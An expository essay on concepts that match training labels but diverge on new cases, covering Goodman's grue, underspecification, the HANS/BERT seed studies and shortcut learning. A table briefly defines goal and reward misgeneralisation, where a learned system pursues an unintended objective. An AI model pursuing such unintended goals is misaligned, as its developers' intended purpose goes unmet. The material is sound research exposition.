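# Concepts that agree on training cases but come apart on novel ones

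## When do two concepts agree on every known case and still differ?

Developers train a machine-learning model to apply a concept by giving it examples, such as photographs labeled "cat" or "dog", and adjusting it until its answers match the labels. The concept they want it to learn is the intended concept. Usually, other concepts give the same label as the intended concept on every training example but a different label on some example outside the training data. Each of these is a rival, and a case where a rival and the intended concept give different labels is a diagnostic case. The training data contain no diagnostic cases for these rivals, so a perfect score on that data doesn't show whether the model learned the intended concept or a rival.

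This problem predates computers. In the twentieth century, philosophers of language explained how two expressions can apply to the same things but differ in meaning, and philosophers of science asked why people extend some patterns in their evidence to new cases but not others that fit the evidence equally well. In machine learning, the consequences range from a classifier mislabeling photographs with unusual backgrounds to a deployed system pursuing a goal its developers never intended. The philosophers' vocabulary is still the clearest for describing these failures.

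### Extension and intension

In *Two Dogmas of Empiricism*, Quine (1951) defined the extension of a general term as the class of all things the term is true of. The extension of "dog" is all the dogs. In his now-standard example, perhaps every creature with a heart also has a kidney, and every creature with a kidney also has a heart. The terms "creature with a heart" and "creature with a kidney" would then be co-extensive but still differ in meaning, because one concerns an organ that pumps blood and the other an organ that filters it.

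The "perhaps" is wise, because a patient who has lost both kidneys and lives on dialysis has a heart and no kidney. The phrases may well be co-extensive over healthy members of familiar species, but not once the range includes such patients. Any claim that two concepts are co-extensive therefore has to specify a range, which may be the training cases, all actual cases or all possible ones.

The two phrases share an extension but differ in what the logician Rudolf Carnap called their intension. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Rudolf Carnap* lays out his semantics of the 1940s, whose central device is the state-description. This is a list that contains, for every basic sentence of a language, either that sentence or its negation, and so describes one complete way things might be. A tiny language with two basic sentences, "Rex has a heart" and "Rex has a kidney", allows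 four state-descriptions. Both sentences are true in one, both are false in another, and only one is true in each of the other two. For Carnap, two sentences have the same intension only if they agree in every state-description, so these two have different intensions, whatever organs Rex in fact has. The rules of the language alone determine an intension, but the extension also depends on which state-description is true. The philosopher David Lewis later described Carnap's intensions as "extension-determining functions". Given a possible situation, such a function returns the set of things the term applies to in that situation.

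Quine distrusted this apparatus. In the same essay that contains the hearts and kidneys example, he argues that nobody had managed to draw a clear line between agreement that rests on meaning and agreement that rests on accidental fact. His doubt matters less here because much of what people need to know about a trained model concerns actual cases, such as whether a photograph will turn up that fits one concept but not the other. People can answer that without a theory of meaning. Quine also described something very close to the developer's predicament when he discussed how philosophers sharpen a vague word. He observed that two definitions can both preserve the word's use in the contexts where its use is already clear, and still "diverge elsewhere". For the developer, the training data are the clear contexts.

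Two concepts may differ even if they agree in every possible situation. Guigon (2015), in *Coextension and Identity*, discusses triangular and trilateral figures alongside the hearts and kidneys example. A figure is triangular if it has three angles and trilateral if it has three sides. Every possible triangular figure is trilateral, so Lewis's function returns the same set for both concepts in every situation. Yet calling a figure triangular seems to say something about its angles, and calling it trilateral something about its sides. Philosophers call such fine distinctions hyperintensional, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hyperintensionality* (2021) gives more examples. "2+2 = 4" and "equilateral triangles are equiangular" are both true in every possible situation but are about different things. A 40% chance of getting a job is the same prospect as a 60% chance of not getting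 it, but people who hear it put the first way are more inclined to expect success.

Some philosophers have tried to explain these intuitions away. Guigon argues that a nominalist, roughly someone who denies that properties exist over and above the things that have them, can coherently hold that "triangular" and "trilateral" ascribe the same thing to a figure, and can hold the same even of having a heart and having kidneys. This position concerns properties and still allows the predicates to differ in meaning. Guigon compares them to "water" and "H2O", which may once have had different meanings and yet picked out a single property. Whether agreement on all possible cases amounts to sameness therefore depends on whether one is comparing properties or meanings.

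### Goodman's riddle

The American philosopher Nelson Goodman used two predicates that agree on every observed case to raise a problem about evidence. In *A Query on Confirmation*, Goodman (1946) supposed that someone had drawn a marble from a bowl on each of the ninety-nine days up to and including VE Day, and that every marble was red. Anyone would expect a red marble on the hundredth day. Now let S mean "is drawn by VE Day and is red, or is drawn later and is not red". All ninety-nine marbles are S as well as red. If they support the prediction that the next marble will be red because they are all red, they should also support the prediction that it will be S, and therefore not red, because they are all S. The formal theories of confirmation at the time, including Carnap's, gave no reason to treat the two predictions differently.

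In his later book *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast*, Goodman replaced the marbles with emeralds and named the predicate "grue". A thing is grue if it is green and examined before some future time *t*, or blue and not examined before *t*. A stone does not have to change colour to be grue. If every emerald examined so far is green, then every one of them is also grue, because *t* has not arrived. The hypotheses "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" therefore fit the evidence equally well, but they conflict over every emerald not examined before *t*, which would be green under the first hypothesis and blue under the second.

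In the eighteenth century, David Hume asked why past regularities should justify any prediction at all. Scorzato (2025) points out in *A not-too-simple solution to Goodman's New Riddle of induction* that Goodman's question differs from Hume's, because even someone who has given up on answering Hume still has to explain why some hypotheses count as legitimate conjectures while others with the same support do not.

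Predicates like "grue" need not mention a time, although the usual first objection to "grue" is that its definition does and the meaning of "green" does not. Goodman noted in 1946 that S could just as well mean "is red and is not marble 100, or is not red and is marble 100", with the numbers serving only as names. Judged by form alone, "grue" is also no less natural than "green". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* shows this with a partner predicate, "bleen", which applies to blue things examined before *t* and to green things not examined before *t*. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" as basic words would have to define green things as those that are either examined before *t* and grue, or not examined before *t* and bleen, so in that language the definition of "green" would mention a time. Goodman's own answer relied on which words people have in fact used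 for prediction, but according to Scorzato no solution is widely accepted even now.

### The red pixel

*Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Aaronson, Lee and Li, 2026) shows a gap in the theory of machine learning with an example that has the same structure as Goodman's, but uses photographs instead of emeralds. A neural network learns to tell photographs of cats from photographs of dogs. By accident, the top-left pixel is red in every training photograph. Let *x* be 0 for a cat and 1 for a dog, and let *y* be 0 if the pixel is red and 1 if it is yellow. The developers want the network to learn *x*, but it might instead have learned *x* XOR *y*, where XOR ("exclusive or") gives 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. This rule gives the correct animal when the pixel is red and the opposite animal when it is yellow.

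| Animal | Top-left pixel | In the training data? | Verdict of *x* | Verdict of *x* XOR *y* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | red | yes | cat | cat |
| dog | red | yes | dog | dog |
| cat | yellow | no | cat | dog |
| dog | yellow | no | dog | cat |

Developers usually check that a model has not merely memorised its examples by setting some data aside before training and testing the finished model on it. That check cannot separate the two concepts here, because the held-out photographs come from the same source and also have red pixels. A network that computes *x* and a network that computes *x* XOR *y* both score 100%. On photographs with a yellow pixel, the first still scores 100% and the second scores zero. If half the photographs that people later submit have a yellow pixel, the second network is right half the time, which is no better than chance. It can still tell the animals apart, though,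 since reversing its answers on the yellow-pixel photographs would make them all correct.

Aaronson and colleagues acknowledge that nobody seriously expects a real network to fail in this way, but they object that the classical theory of learning does not explain why it won't. The two rules fit the data equally well and, on their account, are almost equally easy for a network to represent. The example also has the same symmetry as green and grue. If *z* is *x* XOR *y*, then *x* is *z* XOR *y*, so a learner that had *z* among its basic features would find "cat" the contrived concept. Aaronson and colleagues present the example as a modern version of grue, though in their retelling the emeralds actually change colour on a fixed date. Their remedy is to prefer rules that depend on few features.

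### Four grades of agreement

The examples so far involve agreement over very different ranges, and it helps to put the ranges in order.

Two concepts agree in the weakest sense when they agree on the training cases. These cases are a finite list, so a model that had only stored the list would agree with the intended concept on all of them, even if it could not sensibly classify any other photograph.

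Next comes agreement across the training distribution. A distribution is a source of cases together with the frequency with which it yields each kind of case, and a model generalises when it does well on cases it did not meet in training. One route from the training cases to the distribution is a theorem from the 1980s that Aaronson and colleagues take as their starting point. Suppose that the correct rule is among those the learner can choose from, and that the number *m* of training cases, drawn independently, satisfies

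$$m \ge \frac{C\,d}{\epsilon}\,\log\frac{1}{\delta\,\epsilon}.$$

Here *C* is a constant and *d*, the VC-dimension, measures how varied the available rules are. It is the size of the largest set of cases for which every possible labeling is produced by some available rule. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, every available rule that is right on all *m* training cases is also right on a new case from the same distribution with probability at least 1 − ε. This guarantee correctly includes *x* XOR *y*, because that rule is always right on a distribution of red-pixel photographs.

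The bound is of little practical use for modern networks, because they can learn far too many different rules for the amount of data. A held-out test gives a more useful limit on the error rate. A model that errs on one case in a thousand would get through 3,000 held-out cases without a mistake about 5% of the time (0.999 to the power 3,000 is roughly 0.05). A clean run of that length therefore supports, at 95% confidence, an error rate below about one in a thousand on the distribution the held-out cases came from. The model could still fail on kinds of case that are rare in that distribution.

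The developers usually care about agreement across the situations of use. Cases from the same source as the training data are in-distribution, cases from a different source are out-of-distribution, and use nearly always includes some out-of-distribution cases. Aaronson and colleagues extend the theorem to account for this change of source. Let ρ be the lowest ratio of a case type's probability in training to its probability in use, among all types that make up at least a fraction ε of the situations of use. The old guarantee then holds for the situations of use if ερ replaces ε in the formula for *m*.

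In the pixel example, suppose that half the photographs in use have a yellow pixel, that training and use are otherwise alike, and that ε is at most a half. If one training photograph in a thousand had a yellow pixel, ρ would be 0.001 divided by 0.5, or 0.002, and the formula would give about 500 times as many training photographs, plus a little for the logarithm. If no training photograph had one, ρ would be zero and no amount of training data would be enough. Aaronson and colleagues concede that most of the changes people worry about in practice may be of this second kind, where cases arise in use that training could never have produced.

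Whether the difference matters depends on how the network will be used. If nobody ever shows it a yellow pixel, the rival concept does no harm, just as a vet who sees only healthy animals could treat "has a heart" and "has a kidney" as interchangeable. But uses change, often after the last test. In some new cases, it may also be unsettled whether the intended concept itself applies, a feature philosophers call open texture.

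Agreement on all possible cases is the strongest grade of agreement, and testing can establish it only in toy examples. The pixel example has four kinds of case, so four photographs would be enough if we knew the network used only the two features. But even a black-and-white image of 100 by 100 pixels can take 2 to the power 10,000 forms, far too many to test. When people know that two concepts agree on all possible cases, as with "triangular" and "trilateral", they know it by proof.

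Even this last grade concerns verdicts only, and the basis on which someone reaches a verdict is a separate matter. Imagine two pupils who sort polygons into triangles and the rest. One counts corners and the other counts sides, and as long as both count correctly they never disagree. The converse fails too: two pupils who both count sides will disagree whenever one of them miscounts. So agreement does not establish a common basis, and a common basis does not guarantee agreement. (Saul Kripke's "quus", a rule that matches addition on every sum a person has so far worked out, raises the more radical doubt whether past answers ever fix which rule someone was following.)

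The basis matters because knowing it helps us predict cases nobody has tried. If we show the two pupils a triangle with rounded corners, which is not a polygon, the corner-counter will find no corners, but the side-counter may well still find three sides. An observer could predict this split by knowing how each pupil worked, but not from their perfect scores on polygons alone. Similarly, someone who knew that a network's output depended on the top-left pixel would know which photograph to try next.

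### What the machine-learning terms describe

Machine learning researchers have several terms for this kind of problem, and they apply to different things. Underspecification describes a training procedure that can return many models that score equally well on held-out data but behave differently elsewhere. A spurious correlation is in the data, and a shortcut is a rule that a model has learned by relying on such a correlation.

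The pixel example contains no spurious correlation, because a pixel that is red in every photograph carries no information about the animal. There would be a spurious correlation if, say, the cat photographs had red pixels and the dog photographs yellow ones. A network could then use the shortcut of classifying by colour alone. *x* XOR *y* is not a shortcut in this sense, since it still requires the network to recognise the animal. But it is a rival concept, and a model can acquire a rival concept even when the data contain no misleading feature.

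The remaining two terms concern systems that learn an objective, meaning something to pursue or to score highly. One of them involves a reward model. Developers train a reward model on human or other judgements to score outputs, then use its scores to train another model. The examples in the table are invented.

| Term | What it describes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Underspecification | a training procedure | One training run yields *x*, another yields *x* XOR *y*, and both score 100% on held-out photographs |
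| Spurious correlation | the data | Every cat photograph has a red pixel and every dog photograph a yellow one |
| Shortcut | the learned rule | The network answers "cat" whenever the pixel is red |
| Goal misgeneralisation | the learned objective of a system that acts | A robot that learned to fetch the cat from a red mat skilfully fetches whatever lies on a red mat |
| Reward misgeneralisation | the learned objective that a reward model supplies | Accurate answers were also the longer ones in training, and the reward model gives high scores to long, inaccurate answers |

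## How many different rules fit the same training data?

In the pixel example, four rules fit the training photographs because the photographs leave two labels undetermined, the one for a cat with a yellow pixel and the one for a dog with a yellow pixel. Two of the rules are *x* and *x* XOR *y*. A third labels every animal with a yellow pixel a cat, and the fourth labels every such animal a dog.

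The same count works for any number of features. If each case has *n* yes-or-no features, there are 2 to the power *n* possible patterns. A rule answers yes or no to every pattern, so there are 2 to the power 2ⁿ rules. Suppose the training data show *m* different patterns, each with its correct label. They fix a rule's answer on those *m* patterns and leave it free on the rest, so the number of rules that fit perfectly is

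$$2^{\,2^n-m}.$$

With three features there are eight patterns and 256 rules. Training on four of the patterns leaves 16 rules that fit. Each further pattern halves that number, but the number of rules usually starts out so large that many still fit. With 20 features and a million different patterns in the training data, 48,576 patterns remain unseen, and the number of rules that fit has more than 14,000 digits.

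For any pattern outside the training data, exactly half of the rules that fit output yes. Someone who treated the 16 rules as equally likely would therefore have learned nothing about the other four patterns. One of the 16 gets all four right, one gets all four wrong, and the average is two right. This is why Teney and colleagues (2022) write in *Predicting Is Not Understanding* that a finite set of examples is almost never enough to learn a task. A learner also needs an inductive bias, a tendency to favor some rules over others that fit equally well. Real networks do far better than chance on new photographs, so they must have such a bias, but the count doesn't guarantee that it favors the intended concept.

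### Underspecification

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2022) call a pipeline (the procedure by which developers train and check a model) underspecified when it can return many distinct models that do equally well on held-out data. The paper, first released as a preprint in 2020, gave a common name to failures that researchers in several fields had met separately. In a shorter account for Google's research blog, *How Underspecification Presents Challenges for Machine Learning*, D'Amour and Heller (2021) describe a gap between the requirements developers have in mind and those the pipeline enforces. A typical pipeline enforces only accuracy on held-out data. If the developers also want the model to cope with a new camera, nothing in the procedure selects for that, and whether the model can do it may depend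 on chance during training.

An underspecified pipeline returns models that pass a test on held-out examples from the same source as the training data. This distinguishes underspecification from overfitting, which the test detects because an overfitted model does well on its training examples but worse on the held-out ones.

D'Amour and colleagues also distinguish underspecification from a structural mismatch between the training data and the situations of use. Suppose that the pixel's colour identified the animal in all the developers' photographs, including some too blurred for anyone to make out the animal itself. A network that used only the pixel would then outscore one that used the animal's appearance, so choosing the model with the best test score would mean choosing the wrong one. In an underspecified pipeline, by contrast, some of the top-scoring models also behave well in use,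 but the pipeline provides no way to identify them.

The simplest of their examples has no neural network in it. It is a standard model of an epidemic in which *S* people are still susceptible, *I* are infected and *N* is the whole population:

$$\frac{dS}{dt}=-\beta\,\frac{S\,I}{N},\qquad \frac{dI}{dt}=\beta\,\frac{S\,I}{N}-\frac{I}{D}.$$

Here β is the rate at which an infected person passes the disease on and *D* is the average length of an infection. Early in the outbreak almost everyone is susceptible, so *S*/*N* is close to 1 and infections grow exponentially at the rate β − 1/*D*. The early data can be used to estimate this difference, but not β and *D* separately. For example, β = 0.3 per day with infections that last ten days and β = 0.7 per day with infections that last two days both give a growth rate of 0.2 per day, so the number of infected people doubles about every three and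 a half days. But the first outbreak peaks with about 30% of the population infected at once, and the second with about 4.5%.

D'Amour and colleagues fitted such a model to the early part of a simulated epidemic. The values they obtained depended on where the fitting procedure started, and fits that matched the early data equally well predicted very different peaks. Testing the fits on held-out early days would not have distinguished them, since they all match those days too. The model has only two unknown numbers, so underspecification doesn't require the flexibility of a modern neural network.

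### What changes when only the seed changes

For their larger experiments, D'Amour and colleagues trained the same kind of model on the same data many times, changing only the random seed. This number starts the computer's random-number generator, which determines such things as the network's initial weights (the adjustable numbers inside it) and the order of the training examples. Developers have no reason to prefer one seed to another. The researchers then compared how much the models varied on the ordinary test with how much they varied on a stress test, which uses cases that differ from the training data in a chosen way.

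The image experiment used fifty copies of ResNet-50, a widely used classifier, and ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs. On ordinary ImageNet photographs, the copies averaged about 76% accuracy, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. D'Amour and colleagues report that on pixelated versions of such photographs, the average fell to about 20% and the standard deviation rose to about 2.4 points. The wider spread reveals underspecification, because the fifty networks had performed almost identically on ordinary photographs. The lower average shows only that pixelated images are hard for this kind of network. Much more training data did not remove the effect, since D'Amour and Heller describe a similar pattern in thirty runs of a larger model first trained on 300 million images, even though the runs differed only in the last stage of training.

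The medical imaging experiments were closer to uses where a model's errors could harm someone. One pipeline trained models to detect eye disease caused by diabetes in photographs of the retina, and the stress test used images from a type of camera absent from the training data. Another trained models to recognise skin conditions, and the stress test compared their accuracy across patients with different skin types. In both cases, the seed made little difference to overall accuracy and a larger difference on the stress test. D'Amour and colleagues plot these spreads and test their statistical significance, but don't state them as ranges. The significance tests matter because accuracy on a small group of patients will vary from run to run through sampling alone.

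D'Amour and colleagues also examined models built on BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. The random seed affected how strongly a model relied on gender correlations, such as the one between gender and occupation, but scores on ordinary language tasks stayed close. Someone choosing a model by test score could not have told which one relied most on the stereotype.

The last case concerned medical records. The models predicted acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function, and could use physiological signals, such as a blood test result, or operational ones, such as the hour when staff ordered the test. Operational signals may predict well in one hospital and badly in another with a different routine. On ordinary records, the models' scores differed by about 1.1 to 1.2 points, depending on the time window. When D'Amour and colleagues shifted the times in the records,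 the difference grew to between 1.4 and 1.6 points, and when they also removed laboratory tests, it grew to between 1.6 and 2.0. The difference therefore less than doubled, whereas it grew more than twentyfold for the pixelated photographs. They found underspecification in every field they examined, but its size varied a great deal.

### One hundred BERTs

A test of grammar produced a much wider spread. In natural language inference, a model decides whether one sentence, the premise, entails another, the hypothesis, contradicts it, or does neither. MNLI, a standard dataset for this task, has 392,702 training pairs. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) suspected that models trained on MNLI learned to answer "entailment" whenever every word of the hypothesis also appears in the premise. This crude rule gives the right answer for the premise "The judge was paid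 by the actor" and the hypothesis "The actor paid the judge". It wrongly gives the same answer if the premise is changed to "The actor was paid by the judge".

They found 2,158 training pairs that support the word-overlap rule and 261 that contradict it. Word overlap is therefore not strictly a rival concept, because the training data contain some diagnostic cases. But a model that got all 261 wrong would lose less than 0.07 percentage points of accuracy on the training set. Of the 261 pairs, 133 have a negation in the premise and none in the hypothesis, so a model could account for about half of them by adding a rule about "not" and keep the overlap rule for everything else.

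McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen built HANS, a set of 30,000 sentence pairs, to separate the overlap rule from a grasp of grammar. It covers word overlap and two narrower versions of the same rule. One accepts any hypothesis that is an unbroken stretch of the premise, and the other accepts any that is a complete grammatical unit of it. For each of the three rules, the researchers wrote five sentence templates on which the rule gives the right answer and five on which it gives the wrong one, then generated 1,000 pairs from each template. They chose words that made both sentences in a pair plausible, so that a model could not succeed merely by rejecting absurd hypotheses, such as a book reading a student.

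The pairs are harder for people than ordinary MNLI pairs. Crowd workers got 76% right and three linguists got 97%. The crowd workers did about equally well whether the correct answer was entailment (75%) or not (77%), so the overlap rules probably didn't cause their mistakes. By contrast, all four models in the study were nearly perfect on pairs where the overlap rules give the right answer, and mostly scored below 10% where the rules give the wrong one.

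One of the four was a single BERT model, so there was no way to tell how much of its result was luck. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, therefore trained one hundred. All of them started from the same BERT, already pretrained on a large body of text, and were fine-tuned, or trained further for a specific task, in the same way. They differed only in the initial weights of the small classifier on top of BERT and the order of the MNLI examples.

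The table gives the hundred models' accuracy on MNLI pairs held out from training and on the five kinds of HANS pair where the words overlap but the correct label is "non-entailment".

| Kind of pair | Example (the first sentence does not entail the second) | Lowest | Mean | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary MNLI | (all three answers occur) | 83.6% | 84% | 84.8% |
| Subject and object swapped | The doctor visited the lawyer. / The lawyer visited the doctor. | 0% | 19% | 66% |
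| Prepositional phrase | The tourist by the manager saw the artists. / The artists saw the manager. | 4% | 41% | 76% |
| Relative clause | The actors saw the author who the judge advised. / The author saw the judge. | 9% | 33% | 67% |
| Conjunction | The doctors saw the athlete and the judge. / The athlete saw the judge. | 12% | 45% | 72% |
| Passive | The student was stopped by the doctor. / The student stopped the doctor. | 0% | 1% | 4% |

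The hundred runs' scores spanned 1.2 points on the ordinary test but 66 points on pairs that swap subject and object, even though that distinction is basic to English grammar. Guessing would score 50% on the HANS pairs, so even the best models had only partly given up the overlap rule. The single BERT in the original HANS study scored 0% on the swapped pairs, which could easily be mistaken for a property of BERT in general, but the mean over a hundred runs was 19%.

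Some of the spread between runs is sampling noise, since every test is a finite sample of cases. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training* (2023) reports an experiment that fine-tuned the smaller version of BERT 1,000 times to recognise paraphrases. The runs' error rates on the test set had a standard deviation of 0.80 points, but the estimated figure with unlimited test cases was only 0.21. For the larger version of BERT, the two figures were 2.24 and 2.08, so nearly all of that variation came from real differences between the runs. Sampling noise can't explain the HANS result, because with 1,000 pairs of each kind, the standard error of a model's score is at most about 1.6 points.

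The hundred models also seem to fall into groups. McCoy and colleagues suggested that training can end in many different places that are equally good by the measure used in training, so small accidents determine where each model ends up. Later work supports this. If we picture a model's error as the height of a landscape, with a location for every possible setting of the weights, training is a walk downhill. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes a finding by Juneja and colleagues that models which handle the overlap pairs fairly well lie in a separate valley from models which fail on them. This suggests that the two groups reached different solutions, rather than making different amounts of progress towards the same one.

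### What comparing seeds can't show

Comparing models trained with different random seeds is a useful test because it can work without an answer key. If two models give opposite answers to a yes-or-no question that has a correct answer, one of them is wrong. Even if we don't know which one, their disagreement shows that training did not determine the answer.

Agreement between runs proves much less, because runs that all learn the same rival concept also agree, and the error stays hidden. In the last row of the table, for example, the hundred models all score between 0% and 4% on passive sentences. Someone who saw only that narrow spread would conclude that the pipeline had settled how models handle passives. In a sense it had, but every model was nearly always wrong. The models also failed on sentences joined by "or". "The judges resigned, or the athletes saw the author" does not entail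 that the athletes saw the author, but no model scored above 3% on such pairs. McCoy, Min and Linzen noticed these failures because they had the correct answers to compare against.

On the ordinary test of 9,815 held-out MNLI pairs, all one hundred models gave the right answer to the same 6,526 pairs and missed the same 526. Some of the 526 are probably mislabeled. Others needed world knowledge or counting, and some had high word overlap without entailment. McCoy and colleagues take the errors on these high-overlap pairs as further evidence that the models had learned the overlap rule.

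A small number of runs may also miss a rule that training sometimes produces. If one run in twenty learns the rule, there is about a 60% chance that none of ten runs will. Changing the seed also explores only some of the rules that fit the data, because runs with the same architecture, training method and pretrained starting point share most of what favours one rule over another. D'Amour and colleagues warn that variation between seeds understates the problem, and McCoy, Min and Linzen expected more variation if the pretraining had differed as well. Teney and colleagues forced models to rely on different features of the data, and standard training had missed most of the useful features these models found.

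### Seeds in large language models

BERT is tiny by present standards, and there is less evidence about larger models because repeated training is expensive. The most systematic collection, *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025), contains only fifty pretraining runs of the Pythia language models, with ten seeds at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters (weights). A 2026 review, *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, summarises training in these runs as broadly stable, with some identifiable outliers. It also cites evidence that a language model can retain an identifiable trace of the seed that produced it.

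Average stability can still hide differences on rare material. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared the probabilities that models trained from different seeds assign to the next token, a word or piece of a word. The models first became more alike, then diverged sharply, and all but the smallest later slowly converged again, with larger models doing so faster. Convergence was weakest for infrequent tokens and for content words such as nouns and verbs, and strongest for frequent tokens and for function words such as "the" and "of". This roughly fits the counting argument, since the training data constrain a model least where they offer the fewest examples. The faster reconvergence of larger models gives some reason to hope that scale reduces variation between seeds, but models that converge on the same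 probabilities could still share a mistake.

*Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025) reports that changing the random seed used in fine-tuning changes both a model's overall score on standard language benchmarks and its answers to individual questions. Two runs with the same average score can get different questions right. Researchers often don't check for this variation. The paper cites a 2022 review of 85 language-processing papers in which more than half used seeds in a risky way, and 24 relied on a single fixed seed.

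The seed matters less when the training data bear directly on the behaviour. In *Do Language Models Know What Not to Say?* (2026), fine-tuning GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, on altered text strengthened or weakened its preference for certain verb constructions. The preference shifted in the predicted direction for all five seeds. Where it strengthened, the change ranged only from 0.66 to 0.84.

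*Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) traces human-like cognitive biases in language models to their source, partly by repeating the fine-tuning with three different seeds. The seed caused some variation, but pretraining had a larger effect. Models with the same pretrained base had more similar biases than models that shared only their fine-tuning data. Several fine-tuned versions of one base model may therefore agree because they inherited the same bias.

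## How does a feature that accompanies the answer replace it?

Most cows in photographs stand on grass, so a network can do well at labeling photographs "cow" by detecting grass. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes networks that fail to recognise a cow on a beach, and others that label an empty green hillside as a herd of grazing sheep. "Stands on grass" is a more ordinary rival concept than *x* XOR *y*, the rule about the red pixel, because grass does carry information about the animal. The correlation between grass and the label is spurious, and the grass rule is a shortcut.

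According to *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021), one condition for a spurious correlation is that some factor is informative, in the training data, about both the features of the input and the label. In the cow photographs, this factor is the location, which determines the background and makes some animals much more likely than others.

Training then favours any feature with such a link. A classifier gives each label a probability, and training adjusts the network's weights to reduce a penalty called the cross-entropy loss. The loss on one photograph is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the network gave to the correct label. With two labels, a network that is guessing gives each a probability of 0.5, for a loss of 0.69. If every cow stands on grass and no other animal does, a network that detects grass can give the correct label a probability of 0.99, which cuts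 the loss to 0.01. Learning what a cow looks like could then reduce the loss by at most another 0.01. The loss depends only on *p*, whichever feature the network used. Geirhos and colleagues note that this loss encourages networks to stop learning once they have found a simple predictor.

As with the red pixel, a held-out test can't reveal the substitution, because the cows in the held-out photographs stand on grass too.

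### From useless rules to the intended one

Geirhos and colleagues trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In every training picture, a star appeared at the top right or bottom left, and a moon at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but did no better than guessing when the position no longer matched the label, so it had learned position instead of shape.

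They use the example to sort decision rules into four levels, starting with all possible rules and narrowing the set at each level. The table shows which rules are eliminated at each step and the intended rule that remains.

| Kind of rule | Training pictures | Held-out pictures, same source | Pictures with the link broken | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-solution | fails | fails | fails | Answer "star" if any pixel is white |
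| Overfitting rule | passes | fails | fails | Look the picture up in a stored list |
| Shortcut | passes | passes | fails | Answer "star" at the top right or bottom left |
| Intended rule | passes | passes | passes | Judge by shape |

The moons were also smaller than the stars, so a network could have told them apart by counting white pixels. Pictures with shapes of random sizes would expose a network that counts pixels but not one that relies on position. A test like this rules out only the shortcuts whose link to the correct answer it breaks.

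The taxonomy classifies rules only by which tests they pass, so *x* XOR *y* would also count as a shortcut, even though a network that uses it has to recognise the animal. Which rules reach the top level also depends on what the developers want. Someone who wanted to sort pictures by position would call shape the shortcut, and Geirhos and colleagues accept that the intended solution is "in the eye of the beholder".

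### Perfect and imperfect correlations

In the star-and-moon pictures, shape and position both predict the label perfectly across the whole training distribution, so no amount of further data from that source would show which one the developers meant. Geirhos and colleagues repeat a similar anecdote about rats that seemed to find their way through a maze by subtle differences in colour, which was surprising because rats see colour poorly. The rats were in fact smelling the paint. Each colour had its own odour, so the experimenters found this out only when they controlled for smell.

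When the correlation is imperfect, the training data contain counterexamples, and the question is why the network makes so little use of them. To study this, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built a dataset called Waterbirds. They cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto new backgrounds, so that 95% of the waterbirds in the training set appear against water and 95% of the landbirds against land. The network has to classify each bird as a waterbird or a landbird. About 240 of the 4,795 training images break the pattern, including 56 waterbirds on land. A rule that used only the background would misclassify all of these, so the training data are enough to rule it out.

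Average accuracy barely falls when a network fails on the rarest combination of bird and background. Waterbirds on land make up about 1.2% of the training images, so if the test images have the same proportions, a network that gets every one of these birds wrong loses only 1.2 percentage points. Sagawa and colleagues therefore divided the images into four groups, one for each pairing of bird and background, and measured the accuracy in each. The lowest of the four is the worst-group accuracy. A network that used only the background would have an average accuracy of 95% and a worst-group accuracy of zero.

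Ordinary training minimises the average loss over all the images. Sagawa and colleagues compared it with group-robust training, which minimises the average loss in whichever group has the highest:

$$\min_{\theta}\;\max_{g}\;\frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i\in g}\ell(\theta;x_i,y_i).$$

Here θ stands for the network's weights, *n*<sub>*g*</sub> is the number of training images in group *g*, and ℓ is the loss on one image *x*<sub>*i*</sub> with label *y*<sub>*i*</sub>. In practice, the procedure keeps a weight for each group and raises it while that group's loss is high, so mistakes on waterbirds on land soon count for much more than the group's 1.2% share of the training images.

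Sagawa and colleagues ran the comparison on two other datasets. In CelebA, which contains celebrity faces, the label is hair colour, and only 1,387 of the 162,770 training images show blond men. In MNLI, which contains the sentence pairs on which the hundred BERTs trained, words such as "never" tend to appear with the label "contradiction".

| Dataset | Ordinary training: average | Ordinary training: worst group | Group-robust training: average | Group-robust training: worst group |
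|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 97.0% | 63.7% | 93.5% | 91.4% |
| CelebA | 94.9% | 47.8% | 92.9% | 88.9% |
| MNLI | 82.8% | 66.4% | 81.4% | 77.7% |

The ordinary network had learned something about birds, since its worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was well above zero. Group-robust training raised worst-group accuracy by almost 28 points and lowered average accuracy by 3.5. The lower average is expected, because the background is a good clue when the test images follow the training pattern.

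In a run with standard settings, the ordinary network labeled every training image correctly, including the 56 waterbirds on land, but it got only 60.0% of the test images in its worst group right. The gap suggests that it had memorized many of the exceptions individually without learning from them what a waterbird looks like.

Memorisation also undermines group-robust training. Once the network gets every training image right, the loss in the worst group is close to zero, so the new objective has almost nothing left to reduce. With standard settings, ordinary and group-robust training both had a worst-group accuracy of 41.1% on CelebA. Sagawa and colleagues therefore had to prevent the networks from fitting every training image, either by stopping training early or by adding a strong penalty on large weights. With the penalty, ordinary training on Waterbirds fit the typical images at the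 expense of the exceptions, and worst-group accuracy was 35.7% in training and 21.3% in the test. Group-robust training with the same penalty reached 97.5% and 84.6%.

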